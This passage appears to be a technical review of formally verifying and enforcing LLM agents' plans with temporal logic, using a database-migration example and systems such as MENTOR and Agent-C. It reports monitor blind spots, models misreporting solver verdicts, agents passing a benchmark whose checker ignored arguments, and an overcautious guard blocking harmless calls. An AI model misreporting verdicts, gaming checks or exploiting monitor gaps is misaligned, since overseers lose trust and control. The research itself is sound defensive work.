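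Even on familiar tasks, the 95% guarantee holds only on average across instructions. If GPT-4o outputs k nine times out of ten, k is the only option left, and the system writes it without consulting DeepSeek or the user, even if k is wrong. The guarantee also depends on how whoever prepared the examples interpreted ambiguous sentences. A user who interprets them differently will find more errors than the target allows.

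*SCP-NL2TL* describes a system that decides whether to accept a translator's formula, without changing the translator. GPT-5.2 turns the formula back into English, and GPT-5.4 rates how well the result matches the original instruction. The system also translates the instruction five times and measures how often the formulas agree. It averages the two measures into a suspicion score and rejects any formula whose score is above a threshold.

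The threshold again comes from examples with known answers. With n examples and a risk budget α, the system accepts as many formulas as it can while keeping

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 examples and an error budget of 10%, the check can accept at most 19 wrong formulas. A new instruction then has at most a 10% chance of producing a formula that is both wrong and accepted. This guarantee requires the examples and the new instruction to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

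The budget limits wrong accepted formulas as a share of all instructions, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be much higher than the budget. In the experiments with signal temporal logic, the system accepted 34.7% of formulas at a 10% budget. If it used the whole budget, about 29% of the accepted formulas were wrong, compared with 48% of all GPT-5.2's translations. An engineer could easily misread "10% risk" as meaning that 90% of accepted formulas are right.

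A system can stay within its error budget by rejecting every formula. This happened on the least nested LTL requirements at budgets of 5%, 10% and 15%, because GPT-5.2 made too many errors for any threshold to qualify. When the researchers set the threshold on the most complex signal-logic instructions and applied it to simpler ones, wrong accepted formulas rose to 15.1% of the middle-complexity group. A filter for screening out unfamiliar instructions did not reduce that figure.

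### Asking which runs are acceptable

A program can find a trace that satisfies only one of two candidate formulas, so the engineer only has to judge whether that trace is acceptable. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) gives a procedure for LTLf. It checks all short traces, shortest first, until it finds one on which the formulas differ. If no short trace works, it builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which they differ. If that automaton accepts nothing, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the engineer's answer about a single distinguishing trace is enough to eliminate one of them.

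Suppose a model offers two translations of "do not delete before verifying". The first is ¬d W v. The second is F(v ∧ F d), which is true when the agent verifies at some step and deletes at that step or later. With only d and v, there are four one-step traces.

| Trace | ¬d W v | F(v ∧ F d) |
|---|---|---|
| { } | True | False |
| {v} | True | False |
| {d} | False | False |
| {v, d} | True | True |

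The shortest separating trace is therefore { }, a run in which the agent neither verifies nor deletes. This run breaks no prohibition, so the answer should be "acceptable", which eliminates the second formula. But an engineer who wants the old copy gone might well answer "not acceptable" because the job isn't done. That answer would eliminate the correct formula and leave one that allows the run {d}, {v}, {d}.

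The engineer gets a better question if the search is restricted to runs that contain a delete command and have at most one event per step. The procedure allows this because it accepts a description of the feasible traces. The shortest separating trace is then {d}, {v}, {d}, and the engineer has to decide whether the agent may delete, verify and delete again. Few people who wrote the original sentence would say yes. The restriction also removes questions that make no difference to the job. For example, ¬d W v and ¬d U v agree on every run that contains a deletion, so the engineer doesn't need to choose between them if F d is already part of the intent.

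The method can find an error only if the candidates differ on it. If the candidates are ¬d W k and ¬d U k, no question will reveal that both omit verification. Long traces are also hard to judge. In LTLtalk, an earlier tool, users accept or reject sample traces of complete formulas, and Mendoza and colleagues object that this becomes difficult when the formula is complex. Checking one sentence at a time with short traces avoids much of that difficulty.

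### How people misread formulas

Most of these methods rely on a person when the automatic part is uncertain. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) presents the first study of people's misconceptions about LTL. The study ran over two years and included three written surveys and one round in which participants explained their thinking aloud. Participants included both learners and researchers. Both formats revealed several misconceptions, which have consequences for the design of tools and new specification languages.

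*Little Tricky Logic* also tests whether people can tell if a particular trace satisfies a formula, because a person can misread a formula's notation or misunderstand what its operators mean. This matters for review because someone who thinks that ¬d U v allows a run without any verification will approve it as a translation of a pure prohibition. If a tool describes the run in words ("the agent makes a backup and stops"), that person can judge the run without knowing what U means.

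The conformal guarantee is also weaker if people misread the options, because it assumes that the user always picks the right symbol. Choosing between U and other operators requires knowledge that people may lack. The nl2spec results also suggest that users make mistakes, since 5 of the 36 formulas were still wrong with Codex, and 15 with GPT-3.5, after users had made their corrections. Some of those errors will have come from how the model assembled the pieces rather than from the users.

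### One author for the subgoals and the specification

Suppose the same model writes both the subgoals and the specification, and grounds "verified the backup" as k each time. Its subgoals include ¬d W k, F d and F n, and its specification is

(¬d W k) ∧ F d ∧ F n

The entailment test passes because the subgoals entail the specification, but neither the subgoals nor the specification requires a deletion to be verified. A monitor built from the specification would therefore also allow an unverified deletion.

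The test is less useful the more often the two authors make the same mistake. Suppose each misreads a sentence in a particular way 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both make that mistake 1% of the time. If the second author repeats the first one's misreading half the time, this rises to 5%. If the second always repeats it, both make it 10% of the time and the test never catches it.

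**Asking the same model again.** Repeated attempts can reveal errors when the model is unsure. In *SCP-NL2TL*, 77.8% of signal-logic translations were wrong when the five attempts disagreed, but 37.5% were still wrong when all five agreed. Translating the formula back into English can also hide an error, particularly if the same model translates in both directions. A model that confuses U with W may write ¬d U v for a pure prohibition, then translate it back as "do not delete until you have verified", which matches the original sentence.

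**Changing the prompt.** Showing the model only the engineer's request, in a separate conversation, stops it from copying its own subgoals into the specification but does not change how it understands the request. *SCP-NL2TL* compares three prompts for judging translations by how often each gives a wrong formula a higher suspicion score than a correct one. Guessing would achieve 50%. The three prompts achieved between 63.0% and 63.5%, and averaging their suspicion scores achieved only 65.6%, which suggests that they mostly miss the same errors. Combining back-translation with repeated sampling, which draws on a different kind of evidence, achieved 70.6%.

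In the tests of ConformalNL2LTL on familiar tasks, adding DeepSeek as a second model at the 99% target cut the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 98.2% to 99.24%. DeepSeek therefore mainly saved the user's time, as one would expect, since the system consults it only when GPT-4o is uncertain. To catch errors that GPT-4o makes confidently, an engineer would need to have both models translate every sentence and compare the formulas.

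Even then, models from different companies can make the same mistake. All six models in Newcomb and Ochoa's study had trouble translating the same requirement about a manual override, mostly reversing the same implication. Shared prompts can make this worse. Andresel and colleagues found that their model translated "a and b do not hold" as "not both" or as "neither" depending on the formula in one stored example. Two models given the same example are therefore likely to interpret the phrase the same way.

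An engineer who writes the goal can include conditions missing from the request, such as G(o ∨ k), which any translator that starts from the request will probably leave out. This works best if the engineer writes the goal before reading the model's subgoals, because a plausible plan can make it hard to notice what the plan omits.

An engineer who isn't confident with LTL can write the goal partly as example runs. Two unacceptable ones would already be useful for the migration:

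- The agent makes a backup and deletes the old copy without verifying: {b, o, k}, {d, k}, {n, k}.
- The agent verifies the backup, but it disappears along with the old copy: {b, o, k}, {v, o, k}, {d}, {n}.

A program can test any proposed specification on these traces. The specification with ¬d W k accepts both traces, so the engineer would find the mistake even if every model involved had made it.

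## Checking a model's plan before it runs

A plan is more detailed than a list of subgoals because it names the commands to run and can state what happens when one fails. Model checking tests whether any run of the plan could violate a requirement. It covers only the runs the plan can produce, whereas the entailment test covers every trace that meets the subgoals.

### One round of repair

A program first turns the plan into a transition system, which consists of states, the possible moves between them, and a label for each state listing the propositions true there. The program then searches for a path that violates the formula. If it finds one, it sends the path to the language model as a counterexample, and the model revises the plan.

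Suppose the model plans to run the migration's four commands in order. Let v be true only when the verification command exits without an error, so v can be false even after the command runs.

| Stage | Command | Possible labels after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make the backup | {b, o, k} |
| 2 | Verify the backup | {v, o, k} or {o, k} |
| 3 | Delete the old copy | {d, k} |
| 4 | Notify the customer | {n, k} |

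The model checker follows both of this plan's possible runs while tracking the three-state automaton for ¬d W v. If the verification succeeds, the automaton moves to the "released" state before the delete command, and the run passes. If the verification fails, the automaton is still in the "waiting" state when the agent deletes the old copy, so it moves to "broken". The counterexample is {b, o, k}, {o, k}, {d, k}. The language model receives it with an explanation, for example that stage 3 deletes the old copy even if stage 2 fails.

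The revised plan deletes only after a successful verification. After a failure, the agent makes a new backup and verifies again. After three failures, it leaves the old copy alone and notifies the customer. Every run now satisfies ¬d W v, but the run with three failures violates F d. No further revision can fix that, because no plan guarantees both formulas if every verification can fail. The engineer has to either assume that one attempt will succeed or replace F d with F v → F d, which requires a deletion only if a verification succeeds.

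If the language model also writes the transition system, it could leave out the branch in which verification fails. The original plan would then pass the check but still be just as dangerous.

The detail in the feedback matters too. *SafePilot* (Xu, Liu and Kong, 2026) describes a problem in which a driver must visit cities C and D before G. A language model proposes the route A, B, C, B, F, G. The system returns the route with the constraint it violates, and the model's next attempt detours through D. On 50 block-restacking puzzles, feedback that included the faulty step and the reason led to noticeably more solutions than feedback that only marked the plan as invalid.

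### What an F1 score of 96.3% measures

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had a language model write both the transition system and the formula. They used a simplified version of PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems described in English. Each problem gives an environment, a goal and a plan, and the only task is to decide whether the plan is valid.

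The language model sees one worked example and writes code for NuSMV, a model checker. It declares a yes-or-no variable for each fact and turns each action into an update that applies only if the action's precondition is true. A "stage" variable makes the actions run in order. The requirement is F goal. In bounded model checking, one of the methods NuSMV offers, a solver looks for a path of length k that makes this formula true:

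Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ "the path violates the requirement"

Init(s₀) means the path begins in an initial state, and each Trans means the system allows the move. Any solution is a counterexample.

| Language model | Method | Correct verdicts | F1 score | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Model checking | 95.89% | 96.30% | 6.87% |
| GPT-5 | Judging the plan directly | 99.59% | 99.65% | 0% |
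| GPT-4o | Model checking | 52.06% | 51.48% | 34.61% |
| GPT-4o | Judging the plan directly | 80.37% | 79.95% | 0% |

The F1 score combines the share of plans declared valid that were valid (99.44% for GPT-5 with model checking) and the share of valid plans that the system recognised (93.34%). The scores exclude plans for which the system gave no verdict, usually because NuSMV could not read the code. If those plans count as errors, GPT-5 with model checking was right on about 89% of plans. GPT-5 did better, in about a third of the time, when it judged the plans itself without model checking.

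The F1 score measures how well the final verdicts matched the known answers, but a faulty transition system can easily give the right verdict when only two are possible. Ramani and colleagues did not systematically check whether the transition systems described the plans correctly, though they did find several cases in which GPT-5's code passed verification without fully capturing the plan's intent.

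The way the code handles preconditions could cause such an error. Suppose GPT-5 writes "delete only after verifying" as a precondition of the delete command, but the plan is to delete, back up, verify and notify. In the transition system, the early delete has no effect because its precondition is false, so the old copy remains and G(o ∨ k) holds. On the real server, the command would run and destroy the only copy.

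Model checking may still be worth using despite its lower score, because it produces code and a counterexample that an engineer can inspect, whereas GPT-5's bare "valid" gives them nothing to inspect. It might also help more with plans that have many branches, where a language model could overlook a rare combination of failures. The PlanBench results don't measure either advantage.

### Getting the transition system right

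An ordinary program can do part of the translation. In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) have a language model write its plan as a short robot program, which a parser converts into an automaton by fixed rules. They also assume that anything the robot can observe may change at any step. In one test, GPT-4o-mini wrote a program for turning right at an intersection that would make the robot stop for a pedestrian and then drive on without checking again. The model checker found the run in which another pedestrian arrives after the stop.

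Because the checker assumes that anything can change, it may reject a good plan over an event that could never happen. This assumption is still safer than using a language model to determine which events are possible. However, it covers only what the vocabulary includes, so the checker will miss any hazard that has no proposition.

Another approach is to fix the rules for actions in advance. *SAGE* (2026), a planner for household robots, checks each action's preconditions against a state with five fields, such as what the robot is holding and which objects are open. A new kind of action may need a new field.

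A language model can also test its own rules. In *LLM+AL* (2025), the model writes rules for how actions change the world, then writes sample questions with the answers the solver should give. For the migration, one question might be whether the old copy can disappear before any delete command runs. If the solver gives a different answer, the rules or the expected answer must be wrong. But if the model's account of the storage system is wrong, it may make the same mistake in both.

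### Who writes the specification and who gives the verdict

Four recent systems divide this work differently. In SafePilot, a language model translates the user's constraints into formulas, and a human expert reviews them before the solvers Z3 and Spot check any plan. *DecoVer* (2026) uses BC+, a language for describing what actions require and change. It splits the knowledge needed for a robot's task into smaller parts and checks that the resulting BC+ programs are well formed and can run.

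*VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) describes a system for household robots in which a language model writes the LTL formula and also judges the plan. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a mission planner for farm robots. One Claude Sonnet 4 agent writes the plan, and another writes an LTL formula from the same request. GPT-5 then looks at sample runs that satisfy the formula and decides whether they match the request. If they do, the model checker SPIN tests the plan against the formula.

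| System | Who writes the specification | What gives the verdict | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePilot | A language model, with review by a human expert | Solvers (Z3 and Spot) | More problems solved than by three simpler versions; the figures appear only in charts |
| *DecoVer* | A language model, as BC+ programs | Checks of syntax and executability | 12.9% higher success rate than Gemini-3-Pro-Preview; 60.9% improvement over GPT-5.1 on logically complex cases |
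| VerifyLLM | A language model | A language model; Spot checks only the formula's syntax | Order errors per plan fell from 16.48 to 9.47 |
| UC Merced planner | A language model, with review by GPT-5 | A model checker (SPIN) | None measured; 63 of 70 attempts succeeded with the checker |

*DecoVer* compares its complete system with other language models, so its gains don't isolate the effect of verification. A program that runs without errors can still contain a false rule, such as one under which a backup survives the deletion of its storage volume.

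Temporal logic contributes little to VerifyLLM's gain. When Grigorev and colleagues removed the translation into LTL, order errors rose only from 9.47 to 9.80, whereas removing the language model's review raised them to 16.48. This is probably because the system passes the formula's propositions to the reviewing model but not its temporal operators. Even with the operators, their sample formula for making tea would not help with order, since it requires only that the robot heats water, adds tea and serves it, each at some point.

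The "order errors" also include mistakes other than wrong order, because the score compares two plans position by position. One missing step near the beginning can make every later step count as an error.

The two Claude agents in the UC Merced planner work separately and compare only the number of tasks each has found in the request, because Zuzuárregui and Carpin noticed that sharing anything more biased the results. When the agents' outputs conflict, the system assumes the formula is wrong if GPT-5 rejects the sample runs, and that the plan is wrong if SPIN finds a violation. If GPT-5 approves an incorrect formula, the system may therefore rewrite a correct plan to match it.

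The test consisted of 14 missions with 6 to 19 tasks, each attempted five times. The system recorded 16 conflicts after the agents agreed on the number of tasks, and it recovered from 10 of them. There was no comparison run without the checker, so it is unclear how many of the original plans were wrong.

The planner's formulas also exclude the operator "always" because they are written in co-safe LTL, a fragment in which a finite part of a run is enough to confirm any formula. An engineer could write ¬d U v but not G(o ∨ k), and a farmer could not require the robot to stay inside the field at all times. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field of about 285 by 275 feet. A 300-foot planting mission, apparently the same one, counts as a success in all five attempts.

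### Joining verified plans

Checking several short plans is easier than checking one long plan, provided that the results still hold when the agent runs the plans in sequence. Yang, Ward and colleagues offer a theorem for this. Let P₁ and P₂ be the automata for two plans. The joined automaton adds moves from states q of P₁ to initial states q′ of P₂. L₁(q) and L₂(q′) are the labels on either side of the join. According to the theorem, the joined plan satisfies a safety property under two conditions:

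1. P₁ and P₂ each satisfy the property on their own.
2. Adding L₁(q) and L₂(q′) to any prefix that is not bad never produces a bad prefix.

The proof is by contradiction. It starts from a run of the joined plan that has a bad prefix, then rules out a violation in P₁'s part of the run, at the join, and in P₂'s part. These cases don't cover violations that combine an event from P₁ with a later event from P₂.

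The rule G(n → G ¬d) forbids the agent from deleting anything (d) once it has notified the customer (n). Suppose P₁ produces {n} and P₂ produces {b}, {d}. Each plan satisfies the rule, and adding {n}, {b} to an acceptable prefix never breaks it, but the joined run {n}, {b}, {d} does. The theorem as stated is therefore false for rules that depend on events further back.

It does hold for the rules in the robot experiments, such as G(pedestrian → X ¬drive). A violation of that rule involves only two neighbouring steps, which are either in the same plan or on opposite sides of the join.

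The theorem's conditions can also be too strict. Suppose an engineer splits the migration into a preparation plan, {b}, {v}, and a clean-up plan, {d}, {n}. The clean-up plan violates ¬d W v on its own, so condition 1 fails even though the joined plan is correct.

A checker can solve both problems by carrying over the state of the rule's automaton from one plan to the next. After the preparation plan, the automaton for ¬d W v is in the state *released*, so the checker starts checking the clean-up plan from that state and accepts the deletion. For the notification rule, the automaton records that the agent has notified the customer, so the checker rejects any later deletion.

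The theorem doesn't extend to "eventually" goals, because its second condition is a check for bad prefixes. The requirement G(b → F v), under which a verification follows every backup, has no bad prefixes on endless runs. Suppose the backup plan produces {b}, {v}, the notification plan produces {n}, and the agent then does nothing more. Both plans satisfy the requirement. But a joined automaton can, by definition, move to the notification plan from any state of the backup plan, including the one right after the backup. The resulting run, {b}, {n}, never includes a verification.

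Requiring each plan to finish before the next one starts would rule out this run. However, separate plans usually achieve separate goals. If one plan satisfies F d and another satisfies F n, neither alone satisfies F d ∧ F n, so condition 1 fails even when the joined plan satisfies both.

Checking each plan against its own goal is not enough, because an earlier plan can make a later one impossible, for example by leaving a write lock on the old server. Safety properties are easier to preserve, because an agent that gets stuck this way breaks no prohibition.

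SafePilot deals with this by planning each subtask from the state that the previous sub-plan reached. If a subtask fails too often, the system goes back and replaces an earlier sub-plan. When a later subtask could undo an earlier one, SafePilot shows the sub-plans to the language model as examples rather than joining them. The model then writes a new plan for the whole task, which SafePilot verifies.

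### Long plans and plans that change

Most plans in these studies have about 5 to 30 actions. SafePilot's two worked examples have 11 and 12. A model checker can easily handle a plan of this size, since 30 actions without branches produce only about 31 states. Branches can greatly increase the number of possible runs. If 20 commands can each succeed or fail, there are over a million, although a checker that merges identical states may have to store far fewer states than that.

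The language models reached their limits first. Zuzuárregui and Carpin found that larger missions led to more syntax errors, and missions of more than 20 tasks exceeded the amount of text the model could handle at once. They suggest splitting such missions into independent parts. SafePilot solved fewer puzzles as the number of blocks rose from 5 to 13. Splitting the goal made each subtask simpler, but the language model still had to track all the blocks.

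A real migration could involve hundreds of commands, and an agent often chooses the next one only after seeing the output of the last. If the agent changes its plan midway, the earlier check does not cover the new plan. The checker then has to test the remaining steps, starting from the database's current state and, as with joined plans, the current state of each rule's automaton.

*SAGE* repairs only the part of the plan for the failing subgoal. This saves planning effort, but a checker should also retest later steps, because they may depend on the part that changed.

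Xu and colleagues argue against verifying a plan one step at a time as the language model writes it, because every step can be acceptable and the plan can still reach a state that makes the goal impossible. SafePilot instead has the model rewrite the whole plan after a failed check. This is possible only before execution, because a better plan cannot restore the old copy once the agent has deleted it. Checking each action during the run can still block a bad command in a plan that nobody verified in advance.

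### Reporting the verdict

After the check, a language model often explains the result to the user, and may misreport it. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, gave five open models a solver's verified answer about whether a logical formula was satisfiable and asked them to report it. Under neutral conditions, only 4 of 240 reports were wrong, all from Llama 3.1 8B. When misleading text accompanied the answer, the models often concluded the opposite, in many cases while repeating the answer correctly. The largest of these models has about 20 billion parameters, so the error rates may not apply to leading commercial models.

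In bounded model checking, "satisfiable" means that the solver has found a violation, so the plan fails. But Ramani and colleagues label valid plans "SAT", presumably because those plans satisfy the requirement. A language model summarising raw solver output could easily confuse the two meanings.

Huang and Deng recommend having a program derive the conclusion from the verdict and show it to the user directly. For the migration, the program could print "Failed: the agent may delete the old copy before verifying the backup", followed by the counterexample. The language model could still add an explanation underneath. The program should also list the formulas and assumptions it used. Otherwise, an engineer who reads "plan verified" might think the check covered G(o ∨ k) when it tested only ¬d W v.

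## Enforcing a specification while an agent works

A runtime check doesn't need a plan in advance. A program tracks the current state of the specification's automaton and blocks any command that would make the specification impossible to satisfy.

### Following the automaton

At any point in a finite run, a monitor can give one of four verdicts on a formula. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) calls them permanent satisfaction, current satisfaction, current violation and permanent violation. A verdict is permanent if no later step can change it. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) proves that a single automaton can give all four verdicts.

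| Step of the planned migration | ¬d W v | F d | F n |
|---|---|---|---|
| {b, o, k} | Currently satisfied | Currently violated | Currently violated |
| {v, o, k} | Permanently satisfied | Currently violated | Currently violated |
| {d, k} | Permanently satisfied | Permanently satisfied | Currently violated |
| {n, k} | Permanently satisfied | Permanently satisfied | Permanently satisfied |

A monitor that follows each formula separately can react too late. Suppose the engineer adds the rule G(n → G ¬d), which forbids deleting after the notification, and the agent proposes to notify the customer before it has deleted anything. Notifying would not permanently violate either the new rule or F d by itself, but no continuation could then satisfy both. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) defines monitoring as reporting a violation or satisfaction at the earliest possible time, which in this example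 requires an automaton for the conjunction of the two formulas.

The monitor can enforce ¬d W v because the command alone shows whether d would be true. But o and k describe the storage after the step, so the monitor would detect that both are false only after the data is gone. To enforce G(o ∨ k), the engineer needs a rule about the command, such as one that forbids a delete command from naming the volume that holds the backup.

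### Why blocking cannot finish a task

According to Basin et al. (2012), Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* showed that a mechanism that monitors a program's execution can enforce only policies that a safety property can describe. F d and F n are not safety properties when a run has no fixed end. If the agent does nothing, the monitor has no action to block, and the customer never hears about the migration.

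If the agent has to issue a "done" command to end the run, the monitor can block that command until the agent has notified the customer. This turns part of the obligation into a prohibition, ¬done W n. The agent could still fail to notify the customer, because it can keep issuing other commands until it runs out of time.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of stalling with existing guards. DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge whether actions follow a policy, blocked 50 calls in a row on one flight-booking task, including harmless look-ups. It demanded user confirmation, which the manual required only for certain actions. AgentSpec, which enforces explicit rules, correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs of another task, but it didn't suggest an alternative, and 5 runs ended without any flight booked.

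### Turning a travel manual into formulas

MENTOR, a system from October 2026, blocks calls and also tells the agent what it may do instead. Its main example is a manual for booking business trips with three rules:

- P1: check the distance before any booking.
- P2: do not book a flight for a trip under 500 km.
- P3: book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

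For a trip from x to y, the first two rules become

¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y)

G(distance_small(x, y) → G ¬booked_flight(x, y))

P1 has the same form as ¬d W v. An agent could satisfy both formulas by checking the distance and stopping, so the specification also contains an obligation:

F(booked_train_ok(x, y) ∨ booked_flight_ok(x, y))

The ending "ok" means the booking system confirmed the booking. A failed attempt counts as a booking under P1 and P2 but doesn't fulfil the obligation. MENTOR fills in x and y during the run and tracks each route separately, so checking Toronto–Chicago doesn't allow the agent to book Toronto–Montreal.

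Three language-model agents write the specification once for each manual. A translator writes the formulas, and an evaluator writes test runs and labels each one as compliant or not. An ordinary program then compares the formulas' results with these labels. The translator can revise a formula or dispute a label, and an orchestrator settles the remaining disagreements. Agreement is evidence but not proof that the formulas are right, because both agents can misread the manual in the same way.

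At run time, another language model acts as the labelling function. It turns the request into a structured event, such as a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago with no urgent reason. It also gives each free-text tool result one of a few labels, such as "500 km or more".

### Checking arguments with a solver

P3 depends on the arguments of a call, which don't fit a fixed list of propositions. MENTOR therefore writes it as a constraint on the arguments a of a flight booking, given the history h:

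a[class] = business → business_allowed(h, x, y)

The function business_allowed is true only if the history establishes both an urgent reason and the lack of an economy seat. Checking a proposed booking is then a matter of evaluating the formula. If the booking fails the check, MENTOR passes the constraints to Z3, a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which can search for values of numbers and strings that make a formula true. For the Toronto–Chicago trip, Z3 has to satisfy

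a[origin] = Toronto ∧ a[destination] = Chicago ∧ (a[class] ≠ business ∨ false)

MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy class. The condition excludes only business class, so first class would also satisfy it. Preventing MENTOR from suggesting first class requires another constraint or a restricted list of candidate values.

The migration's rule about storage volumes has the same form. The constraint a[volume] ≠ backup_volume(h) on every delete command would block a command that wipes the backup's volume, if the history records the right volume.

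### The game between the agent and its environment

The agent chooses its calls but not their results, so MENTOR converts the temporal formulas into a two-player game on a finite graph. The agent picks a call at its vertices, and the environment determines the result at its own. Each vertex represents what the rest of the run must satisfy.

The program analyses this graph in advance and marks calls at each of the agent's vertices. A call is *unsafe* if it violates a requirement immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable. It is *progressing* if it helps to fulfil an obligation that applies but that the agent has not yet met. The method comes from *Follow the STARs* (2025), which uses it to restrict policies learned by reinforcement learning while interfering as little as possible.

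| Situation | Unsafe calls | Progressing calls |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not checked the distance | Any booking; done | Check the distance |
| The distance is under 500 km | Book a flight; done | Book a train |
| The distance is 500 km or more | Done | Book a train or a flight |
| The booking system has confirmed a booking | None of these | Done |

In the example run, the agent first tries to book without checking the distance. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes P1 and suggests the exact distance check to make. The check returns 700 km, which permits flights. The agent then tries to book business class. The game marks a flight booking as progressing, but the argument constraint blocks this one. The agent books economy instead, and MENTOR accepts "done".

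A call that is safe but makes no progress still runs. For example, if the agent checks the distance a second time, it receives the result, a reminder of the duty it has yet to fulfill, and a suggested next call.

MENTOR doesn't let the agent finish while a duty is open, until it reaches a limit on calls. In the main tests, the agent could make 40 calls, and after 25 it could stop even if a duty was still open. Without such a limit, the agent would get stuck if an airline rejected every booking. If the manual allows the agent to give up under some condition r, the formula has to include r, as in F(booked ∨ r).

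### Results over five runs

Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and measured the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded. Their main benchmark, MANTRA, comes from the same research group. Its airline and retail tasks are adapted from an existing customer-service benchmark. In the table, each arrow points from the score without MENTOR to the score with it.

| Tasks | Agent | All five runs succeed | Average success per run | At least one run succeeds |
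|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 airline tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | 34% → 61% | 47% → 65% | 73% → 70% |
| 44 airline tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% → 64% | 67% → 67% | 75% → 70% |
| 57 retail tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | 21% → 40% | 39% → 53% | 61% → 63% |
| 57 retail tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% → 26% | 29% → 41% | 42% → 60% |

GPT-5.4 mini could already complete most of the airline tasks occasionally, and MENTOR mainly made its success repeatable. On retail tasks, by contrast, Haiku 4.5 solved many more at least once with MENTOR, but the share it solved in all five attempts rose by only 3 percentage points, or about two tasks. That rise could easily be chance, since the standard errors on these shares are 5 to 8 points.

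Small models sometimes didn't follow the advice. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, repeated blocked calls or made unrelated ones. When a model's next-word probabilities are accessible, MENTOR can instead set the probability of unsafe calls to zero and raise the probability of calls that make progress. This raised Llama's all-five score from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%, depending on the domain. But Qwen3.6 27B did worse on retail tasks this way, scoring 18% compared with 39% when it received the advice as text.

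### Which model writes the formulas, and which one labels

Claude Opus 5 wrote the specifications for the main tests. Anand and colleagues also tried other models and counted the tasks on which all three of three runs succeeded. With Qwen3 8B as the agent, the results were:

| Model that wrote the specification | Operations tasks | Retail tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% |
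| Claude Sonnet | 34% | 46% |

The operations tasks include procedures such as scanning software before installing it. Claude Sonnet's specification halved the score on these tasks but did not lower it on retail tasks. An engineer therefore can't assume that a model that translates one manual well will translate the next one well.

The labelling model mattered even more on tasks about treating patients. With Qwen3 8B as the agent, the all-three score was 80% when GPT-4.1 did the labelling and between 2% and 7% with five open models that had no special training. A small open model trained on GPT-4.1's labels reached 68%. On retail tasks, the choice of labelling model made little difference.

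### A benchmark that ignored arguments

Anand and colleagues left another benchmark, SOP-Bench, out of their main results because its checker ignores the arguments of tool calls. In its patient-intake tasks, an agent looks up details such as whether a patient's insurance is valid, then passes the results to a registration tool. The simulated tool returns the correct stored answer whatever input it receives, and the checker evaluates only that answer.

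Of the runs the benchmark counted as successful, 68% of Qwen3's and 48% of Llama 3.1's contained a registration that didn't match the look-ups. When MENTOR gave advice as text, none did, because one of its rules compares registrations with look-ups. A formula that only required a look-up before registration would have accepted the faulty runs too.

### Agent-C: constraining the next call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks each call while the language model is generating it. Its rules can refer directly to arguments and earlier results. For the migration, an engineer could write

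Before(delete(db = x), True, f: verify(db = y), x == y && output(f) == "ok")

The agent may delete a database only after a call has verified that same database and returned "ok". The rule applies to any database name.

Agent-C translates the rules, the run so far, and the proposed call into first-order logic, then uses the Z3 solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. It accepts the call only if Z3 finds that one could. Otherwise, with an open model, Agent-C backtracks to the start of the call and has the model generate another. Commercial services don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C prompts their models again instead.

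The tests used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule.

| Agent | Retail, unrestricted | Retail, with Agent-C | Airline, unrestricted | Airline, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.3% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% | 53.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% | 73.6% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
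| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.5% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

Every run with Agent-C followed the rules, as the method guarantees, but this does not ensure that the rules capture the policy. Agent-C beat AgentSpec in most comparisons, though AgentSpec was ahead with Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, at 38.7%.

Backtracking improved task success beyond the effect of checking alone. Replacing it with re-prompting lowered Qwen3-8B's success to 36.5% on retail tasks and 36.7% on airline tasks, while compliance stayed at 100%.

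If the model tries to end a run before making a required later call, Agent-C ends the run in an error state, whereas MENTOR rejects "done" and suggests the missing call.

### LogicGuard: rules learned from earlier runs

In MENTOR and Agent-C, the rules come from a written policy. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, have a language model propose LTL rules after reading finished runs. The rules have the form G(state → X action), where the second part requires or forbids an action. One rule for the game Minecraft is

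G(has_wooden_pickaxe → X ¬craft_wooden_pickaxe)

which stops the agent from making a second wooden pickaxe. During later runs, a program checks every action against the rules and asks the agent for another if one fails.

With LogicGuard, completion on 100 simulated household tasks rose from 47% to 72%. LogicGuard reviewed failed tasks for up to two rounds, and Gokhale and colleagues don't compare this with letting the agent retry without it, so the rules may not account for the whole gain. In Minecraft, the average number of actions needed to mine a diamond fell from 45.5 to 35.8, and the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%. The most common cause of failure on the household tasks was a set of propositions that couldn't express the rule the agent needed.

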